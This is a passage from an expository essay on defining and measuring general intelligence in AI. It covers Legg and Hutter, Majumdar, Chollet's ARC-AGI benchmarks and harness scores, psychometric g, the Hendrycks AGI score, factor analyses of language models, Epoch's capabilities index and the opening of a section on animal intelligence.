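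Researchers have tried to turn the definition into a practical measure. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which Legg wrote with Joel Veness, acknowledges that the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and offers an approximation. Any practical version has to sample a limited number of environments, and the weights make that difficult. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the weights for strongly favouring the simplest problems. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million, and the rules of chess take far more than 20 bits. On this measure, a machine that learned to practise law might gain less than one that got slightly better at a trivial guessing game, a result that few people who talk about progress toward AGI would accept.

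The formula also gives high scores for memorised answers. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, which is the maximum, by looking up AIXI's early moves in a stored table. Nobody could fill in the table, because AIXI's moves can't be computed, but an agent that had one would closely resemble Maudlin's lookup machine.

Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources avoids this problem. A table doesn't adapt, so it isn't intelligent. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible under the other definition, isn't intelligent under Wang's either, because it has unlimited computing power. Wang's definition fits real animals and machines much better, but it doesn't provide a numerical measure. Two researchers who accepted it could still disagree about which of two systems adapts better, and would need a test to decide.

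### "The Relativity of AGI"

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar draws a much more sweeping conclusion from the dependence on tasks. He argues that strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined" unless the speaker specifies a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring performance and a budget for resources such as computing power and time.

Majumdar defines AGI by nine requirements. The five core ones are that the system must succeed on most tasks, adapt to a new task within a limited number of tries, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills it already has, and cope with small changes to a task. The other four concern pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success, and obeying constraints. Each requirement has a threshold. For example, a system might count as broad if it reaches a passing score on 95 percent of tasks drawn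 at random.

The first theorem is that a system can be an AGI relative to one collection of tasks but not another. The proof uses two imaginary worlds, one where the only task is something the system does well and one where the only task is something it does badly. This is correct but proves little, since nobody who talks about general intelligence has a world with one task in mind. The toy case with chess and the coin game makes the point better because its agents face the same three tasks both times.

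A second theorem concerns fragility. Majumdar claims in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI. But the proof adds more of a task that the system fails, and the added share must be larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates 5 percent, more than 5 percent of the tasks must change to disqualify a system that currently never fails. For a system that already fails 4 percent of the time, a change of a little more than 1 percent is enough. Any test with a pass mark has this property, since a student who barely passes could have failed a slightly different exam.

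A theorem on robustness has an error. It states that a system does not meet the robustness requirement if a small change to the tasks, such as rewording them, causes it to fail with any probability above zero. But if rewording causes failures on 1 percent of tasks and the definition allows failures on 5 percent, the system still meets the requirement. The proof holds only if the definition allows no failures.

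Transfer is the use of earlier experience on new tasks. The theorem on transfer limits how far a system's average score on practice tasks can differ from its expected score on new ones. If the system has practised on n tasks and retains I units of information about them, the expected gap is at most √(2I/n). With 10,000 tasks and 50 units, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller I is, the closer the two scores must be, so the inequality supports the opposite of Majumdar's conclusion that measured gains are unreliable when a system retains little information.

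The paper concludes that no computer program can certify AGI, so a machine could never verify that it or its improved successor had achieved AGI. This relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has some given property. But the theorem is about programs that may run without limit, and Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets, so an examiner can let such an agent run until its budget is gone and look at the result. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program, and programmers regularly prove properties of particular programs.

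An examiner could also settle for good evidence. If a system fails 50 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random, ordinary statistical methods give a range of roughly 3.6 to 6.4 percent for its true failure rate. That range is too wide to show whether the rate is above or below 5 percent, but it easily distinguishes this system from one that fails half the time.

Majumdar says that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors if they don't specify the tasks, but many forecasters specify them, at least loosely. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, so the economy determines both the tasks and how much each one matters. OpenAI's claims are therefore vague in places, which is a much smaller fault than being meaningless. It is still sensible to ask for a list of tasks, a scoring rule and a budget, and the budget mattered a great deal when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra later in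 2026.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a different kind of definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by writing the solution into the program or training it on millions of examples. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

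In simplified form, a system's score on a task is the difficulty of going beyond what it has already seen, divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience. Suppose two systems master a task with a difficulty of 12 units, and each starts with 2 units of prior knowledge. The first needs 1 unit of experience and scores 12/(2 + 1) = 4. The second needs 58 units and scores 12/(2 + 58) = 0.2. By this measure, the first is twenty times as intelligent, although both end up equally good at the task.

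Chen and colleagues, who regard efficiency as separate from intelligence, would reject Chollet's definition. But it does help with the critical rationalists' complaint that AlphaGo's programmers had supplied the knowledge. They treated this as a yes-or-no matter, whereas Chollet treats the programmers' contribution as a quantity in the denominator of his measure.

Chollet measured these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did, so nobody can compute them exactly. He therefore designed a test meant to hold them fixed. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by some rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting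 and simple geometry, which roughly equalises prior knowledge. Every puzzle has its own rule and some stay secret, which limits the value of practice.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Language models did badly on the first version for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent and GPT-4o, in 2024, scored about 5 percent, although both could write fluent essays. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5 percent, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, says the benchmark pinpointed when such reasoning systems arrived.

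ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best scored 24 percent on the secret puzzles. Competitors had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Companies that could spend more did better on the public puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq reached 75 percent with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, well above the human level, for less than $8 a puzzle.

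A year later, small systems had caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the secret puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what the goal might be, and then reach it. ARC Prize (2026) says that people find the games easy and even fun, and that nobody can memorise them because some stay hidden. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes, so a machine can't do well by trying everything.

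At first the best models could hardly play. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at mathematics and programming. Two months later ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

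The two scores come from different harnesses, meaning the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness uses an adapter that preserves the model's own hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. Later models showed the same pattern, according to Faisal:

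| Model | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra got its higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that lets the model remember what it was thinking but contains no information about the games. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play worse. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only partly right to attribute the high score to the software around the model. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, but the higher score is the relevant one for judging what the whole system can do. Majumdar's demand that every claim specify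 its resources makes sense here, since the model's score depends on the harness.

The model's effort setting also made a large difference to its score, but only without the adapter. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort, while its cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because it solved the games in fewer actions. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent at every effort setting from medium to maximum. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the game levels.

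These results bear on the argument about AlphaZero. Defenders of critical rationalism said that AlphaZero created no knowledge because, unlike a person, it couldn't work out the rules of a game for itself. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen. ARC Prize reports that it wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. A critical rationalist could reply that these games are tiny and that their designers knew a solution existed, but the original objection no longer holds.

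### What the definition contributed

Chollet's definition has given researchers a problem to work on. Chollet and colleagues report that ARC Prize received 90 papers in 2025, and Faisal reports that it received 708 in 2026. The 2025 entries made heavy use of what ARC Prize calls refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution to a puzzle, checks it against the examples and revises it.

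For *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built an ARC-AGI solver without a neural network to find out what such networks lack. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the best neural system from 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard.

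It is harder to show that any of this explained intelligence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the games, its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, a little like Popper's account of science. Frieder attributes the result to many choices about design, training and hardware, including ways of fitting a large model onto small machines, and not to any one component. The definition gave the engineers a target, which they reached with methods that nobody derived from the definition. There is also little reason to think that OpenAI invented reasoning models because of Chollet, since the models are useful for mathematics and programming as well.

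The definition has been less useful for deciding whether AGI has been achieved. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says that its tests measure the gap that remains. A perfect score on one set of games can't show that the gap has closed for other skills. When o3 did so well in 2024, Chollet wrote that passing the test did not amount to achieving AGI. OpenAI featured the 99.9 percent score prominently in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, but an October 2026 EconoTimes article notes that the result left open whether the model met OpenAI's own economic definition.

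The tests also leave out part of what Chollet wanted to measure. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost of each task, and ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, so both reward some kind of efficiency. Neither counts the huge amount of text and code that a language model was trained on before the test. Chollet's definition puts that experience in the denominator, where it would drastically lower the model's score. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde therefore considers even ARC-AGI-1 unsolved if the aim is to learn from little data. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2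 leaderboard. These scores are much lower than those of the big language models, but they are closer to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it.

The definition works best for showing that AGI has not arrived. If ordinary people can pick up a game in minutes and a machine cannot, the machine doesn't meet ARC Prize's standard, however well it does elsewhere. The low scores of early 2026 were therefore good evidence against the claim that AGI was already here. Chollet has suggested that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Nobody could observe this on a particular day, because designers who found no such tasks might not have looked hard enough.

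ARC Prize is working on a fourth version, which it hopes to release in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. That brings the series closer to Deutsch's definition of intelligence, and also to his difficulty that nobody can list the right answers to such tasks in advance. It may also weaken the comparison with people. Almost anyone can learn to play the games in ARC-AGI-3, but if most people can't invent what the new tasks require, a machine's failure won't show that it lacks anything an ordinary person has.

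## Human intelligence tests and their use on AI models

Psychologists began measuring intelligence before they had defined it, and they still don't agree on a definition. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in 1905 because French schools needed to identify children who required extra help. They could find tasks that separated these children from the rest, such as repeating digits and naming objects, largely by trial and error. Psychologists have now tested people for more than a century, so their work is the closest thing there is to a trial of the view that research doesn't need an agreed definition.

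### One factor in many scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and also tended to be better at telling musical notes apart. He expressed this with correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that researchers have since found overwhelmingly positive correlations between mental tests across many populations and cultures.

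Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a thousand people and gets these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

Spearman proposed that performance on every test depends partly on one general factor, g, and partly on something specific to that test. Suppose vocabulary correlates with g at 0.9, arithmetic at 0.8, puzzles at 0.7 and memory at 0.6. If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with g. For vocabulary and arithmetic that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and for puzzles and memory it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The average of the squares of the four tests' correlations with g is 0.575, so g accounts for 57.5 percent of the variation in the scores.

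Real results are never this neat, but Krakauer reports that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists have also extracted g from different sets of tests that other researchers had built independently, and the results correlated at more than 0.95. Regnault chose the air thermometer because air thermometers agreed with one another, and by that standard g is a very good measurement.

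Some psychologists doubted that one factor was enough. Pothos and Widdows recount in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) that Louis Thurstone identified seven "primary mental abilities" in 1938, including verbal fluency and perceptual speed. Raymond Cattell later separated fluid abilities, which people use on new problems, from crystallized abilities, which depend on what they have learned. Fluid abilities decline with age while crystallized ones grow. In 1993 John Carroll organized most of these findings into a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow skills at the bottom.

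### The symposia of 1921 and 1986

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they understood by intelligence, and fourteen of them replied. Lewis Terman, who had developed the best-known American test, tied intelligence to abstract thinking. Edward Thorndike thought it was the power to give good responses from the standpoint of truth. Others emphasised adjustment to the environment, and Woodrow defined intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity".

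Two years later, Edwin Boring wrote in *The New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this narrow definition as a starting point, which psychologists should use until further observation allowed them to extend it. Read strictly, the definition has the same problem as Bridgman's definition of length, because every new test would measure a new kind of intelligence. Spearman's correlations make the problem less serious, since people who do well on one test usually do well on another.

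Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 symposium in 1986 with about two dozen experts, who didn't agree either. Sternberg and Cynthia Berg counted how often the experts in each symposium mentioned various attributes of intelligence, and the two sets of counts correlated at about 0.5. Both groups often mentioned adaptation to the environment and higher-level thinking. Many experts in 1986 also mentioned people's awareness and control of their own thinking, which had hardly come up in 1921.

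### What the scores predict

Pothos and Widdows note that intelligence tests predict academic success, job performance, health and lifespan. How strongly they predict these outcomes varies a lot. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples with more than 105,000 participants and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades, which means test scores account for about 29 percent (0.54 squared) of the variation in grades. In 2011, Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies of more than a million people who had taken tests when young. A score one standard deviation higher, or about 15 IQ points, was associated with a 24 percent lower risk of death during the studies.

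The estimated correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance has fallen sharply. A much-cited 1998 review put it at 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers hire only some applicants, and reduced the estimate to 0.31. When they later used only data from this century, they got 0.22, which means that test scores account for about 5 percent of the variation in job performance. Psychologists made these revisions by arguing about samples and statistics, without having to agree on what intelligence is.

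### Different causes of the same correlations

None of this shows that g is a thing in the brain. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly. A share index summarises share prices without causing them, and g might likewise summarise test scores without causing them.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised in 1916 that correlations like Spearman's could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small, unrelated processes, which work better in some people than in others. A vocabulary test uses 8,100 of them, chosen at random, and an arithmetic test uses 6,400. On average the tests will share 5,184 processes. If a score is simply the sum of how well each process works, the correlation is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the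 product of the two totals:

5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72

This matches the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic in the table. If the puzzles use 4,900 processes and the memory test 3,600, the other five correlations match too. Someone who sees only the table can't tell whether these people have one general ability or 10,000 unrelated processes.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more realistic version in 2016, in which each test uses some processes specific to its subject and some that many tests share, such as those that control attention. A person who has trouble concentrating would then do worse on vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, even though concentration is only one of several shared processes and isn't general intelligence.

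Han van der Maas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2006, in which abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child who reads well can learn more mathematics from a textbook, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of unfamiliar words. After some years, a child who is ahead in one area tends to be ahead in the others.

Test scores could predict grades and job performance under any of these explanations, so better predictions would not show which one is right. Researchers have to look at how abilities change over time. If van der Maas is right, for example, children who get better at vocabulary should later improve faster at reasoning.

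An explanation of g also cannot account for the abilities that all people share, because factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find g, works on differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no g, but people could still learn languages and trades. It is therefore unsurprising that Pothos and Widdows found little in this research about what, if anything, makes human intelligence special. Researchers have also reported a g factor in mice, so g is very different from what Deutsch wants explained.

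### An AGI score based on human tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this research to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines Carroll's hierarchy with the work of Cattell and his student John Horn. Most major intelligence tests now follow this model.

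The psychologist Kevin McGrew had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how Hendrycks and colleagues, who included McGrew, reduced these to ten. They left out six, including smell, touch and bodily movement, because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or muscles. They also combined two kinds of speed, and split long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving what is already there.

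Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. The tasks are often easy for people. One question asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Other tasks are to recall a story after a delay, to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The paper gives these scores for two OpenAI models:

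| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storage because they could not keep learning from experience. A user could paste a whole book into a conversation and ask about it, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a system's strength hides a weakness. They expected no system to reach 100 within a year. In August 2026, their website still gave only these two models' scores, so there is no official figure for the much stronger models released since.

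The total depends on how the abilities are divided and weighted. Aguilera Briones objects that the people who apply the definition still have to choose the weights, the conditions for memory and the rule for combining the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable. Counting storage and retrieval as a single ability, as McGrew's list does, would raise GPT-5's score only from 57 to 61 percent, but counting only knowledge, writing, mathematics and reasoning would raise it to 90 percent.

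Adding up the scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks a generally intelligent system must be competent in every essential area. One way to require this is to use the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati averages the results of a range of formulas, from the ordinary mean to ones stricter than the geometric mean. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7 percent and GPT-5 a score of 24 percent.

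These figures depend on how zero scores are treated. Fourati replaces each zero with about a millionth of full marks, which puts GPT-5's geometric mean at 16 percent. Replacing the zero with 1 percent of full marks would raise it to about 39 percent. A test with a few dozen questions can hardly distinguish a true ability of 1 percent from none.

Brain injuries pose a more serious problem for the idea that every ability is essential. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new lasting memories of events after an operation in 1953, but two years later he scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test. He would have done very badly on long-term memory storage, which would have ruined his total on Fourati's measure. Yet most people would say he had general intelligence and a severe disability. A machine with the same memory deficit could still be intelligent, even if it were much less useful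 than a person.

Molaison's case also shows what an IQ test leaves out. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure, and psychologists have to establish it for a particular group of test-takers. Repeating a long list of digits backwards is hard for people because it strains their working memory, but a ten-line computer program can do it perfectly, and we learn nothing about the program's intelligence from that. Science News quotes Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, who says that tests for AGI are flawed, just like Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common IQ test in which people complete visual patterns. Critics have long accused IQ tests of bias even when only people take them.

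### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers can also apply psychology's statistical methods to AI models without using its tests. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, and usually find that a single factor accounts for much of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75 percent of the variation across 156 language models and 10 benchmarks. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found one that accounted for about 66 percent across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it general achievement, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

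Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. One component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in these models' scores, much more than the 40 to 60 percent usual in human test scores.

These results do not show that language models have more general intelligence than people. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Release date can have a similar effect on AI models, since older models are worse at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore predicted each model's score from its release date and analysed only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance,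 so the passage of time explains part of the factor but not most of it.

Models' scores on different benchmarks could be correlated for other reasons. Companies release large and small models in the same month, and a larger one usually does better at everything. The models learn from much the same text and use similar designs. Several versions of one company's model are more like one person tested repeatedly than like several people. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at and train their models to do well on them, whereas ordinary people don't train for intelligence tests.

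Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent after companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. He suggests that AI is becoming more specialised rather than more general. But the 64 percent figure comes from only four models, and he concedes that there is too little data to confirm a second factor.

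Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five benchmarks and found that the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. This evidence is weaker than it looks. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so if some are high, others must be low. With five tests of similar spread, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The two mathematics and science benchmarks that require the most reasoning were still positively correlated, which may be real evidence of separate abilities.

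### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to put AI models on a single scale. When it compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models, the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

A simple average of benchmark scores wouldn't work, because no model has taken every test and a score of 60 percent on a hard test means more than 60 percent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve links them:

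expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent and one at 170 about 88 percent. A computer finds the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits all the known scores. Suppose GPT-4 has taken an old test and a newer one, and GPT-5 has taken the newer one and a very hard one. The test they share makes all three tests comparable, even though neither model took all of them. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

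The scale has two fixed points, like a thermometer's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave the two latest values below, and the others come from a list that Epoch AI compiled in August:

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
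| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Scores rose about 12 points in the five months from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, roughly twice the 14-point annual rate. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a range of 159 to 166 and recalculates every score when new results come in.

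Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. Makers of alcohol and mercury thermometers also divided their scales into equal degrees, but the degrees didn't match. IQ steps depend on a statistical model too, and going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Epoch offers one outside check: when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of software task that a model could complete.

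The index is good evidence that AI systems are getting better at a wide range of tests, and Epoch did not have to define intelligence to build it. It is much weaker evidence of how far they are from AGI, because its scale has no maximum and no point that represents a human.

### Does one ability drive the scores?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two possible reasons why models' benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

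The general component accounts for about half the variation in the data, and the title refers to the second component. Models that score high on this second component are good at carrying out long tasks with computers, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This favours the contingent world a little, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and later Claude models have helped to produce major mathematical proofs.

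Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have trained for, and seeing whether the scores still follow general capability. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 come close to such a test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, at 156 and 159 on the index, scored below 1 percent in the games. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161, reached 7.8 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, at 169, reached 62.7 percent without the adapter. A general ability would produce this order. However, three of the four models come from OpenAI, each newer than the last, so OpenAI may also have worked on skills that the games require. Results from models that several companies released at the same time would be more informative.

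### People and machines on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they think there is no correct way to weight the many possible goals and environments. Any formula that produces a single score will therefore have an alternative that is just as plausible and gives a very different answer.

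They add that the human level is an arbitrary standard. People learn languages easily but have a small working memory and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Treating our own mixture of strengths as general intelligence is a bit like a dolphin thinking people are stupid because they can't echolocate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar" and other minds "strange". They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman skills alongside mistakes that hardly any person would make.

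Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weaker where it concerns people. They rely on Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences and refer to poor correlations between people's intellectual skills, but Spearman's positive correlations are among the most reliable findings in psychology. Epoch's index also ranks language models against one another on benchmarks reasonably well. But their argument about comparing people with machines doesn't depend on human skills being poorly correlated or on the index ranking models badly. No single number on Epoch's scale would describe an ordinary adult's results on both PhD-level science and the games in ARC-AGI-3. They would do badly on the science, which would put them far below today's best models, but they would easily beat GPT-5.5 at the games, which would put them well above 159.

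For the same reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel give little weight to machines' IQ scores. Language models can already score above the human average. Skill at IQ puzzles may go with wider abilities in people, but they point out that researchers have found this correlation in only one species. They would be equally cautious about failures. Engineers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

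If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a very capable AI might always have some odd weaknesses. François Chollet would not call such a system an AGI as long as people could keep designing tasks that are easy for humans and hard for it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept that the system really fails at these tasks, but they would not treat the failures alone as proof that it lacks general intelligence, or even outstanding general intelligence.

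## Studies of animal intelligence

Comparative psychologists study how minds differ between species, and for more than a century they have worked with minds that Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call strange. Animals can't read instructions or explain their answers, and their senses, limbs and interests differ from ours.

Animals are also the only candidates for general intelligence besides people and machines, so they are a useful check on any proposed standard. Suppose a critic says that an intelligent machine must be able to solve problems unlike any it has met. Researchers have run experiments on crows and chimpanzees for decades. If the critic still can't say whether a crow meets the standard, there is little reason to expect a clear answer about a newly released machine.

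Some definitions of general intelligence are little help in judging whether crows have it. OpenAI's definition excludes crows because they can't do most paid work, whatever their minds are like. Legg and Hutter designed theirs to cover animals, but nobody can compute a crow's score. Deutsch's definition excludes all animals, but the argument about orcas showed that its defenders could attribute almost any clever behaviour to genes.

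In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, Dornhaus notes that researchers have repeatedly tried to define human uniqueness by a single skill, such as using tools, communicating with symbols or remembering particular events, and then found evidence of that skill in another species. She still considers human language and abstract thought unmatched, but thinks the difference may be one of degree, because human brains are built from the same kinds of cells and genes as other animals' brains.

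### Clever Hans and Morgan's Canon

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher in Berlin, was showing crowds a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery, and Hans often answered correctly even when von Osten was away.

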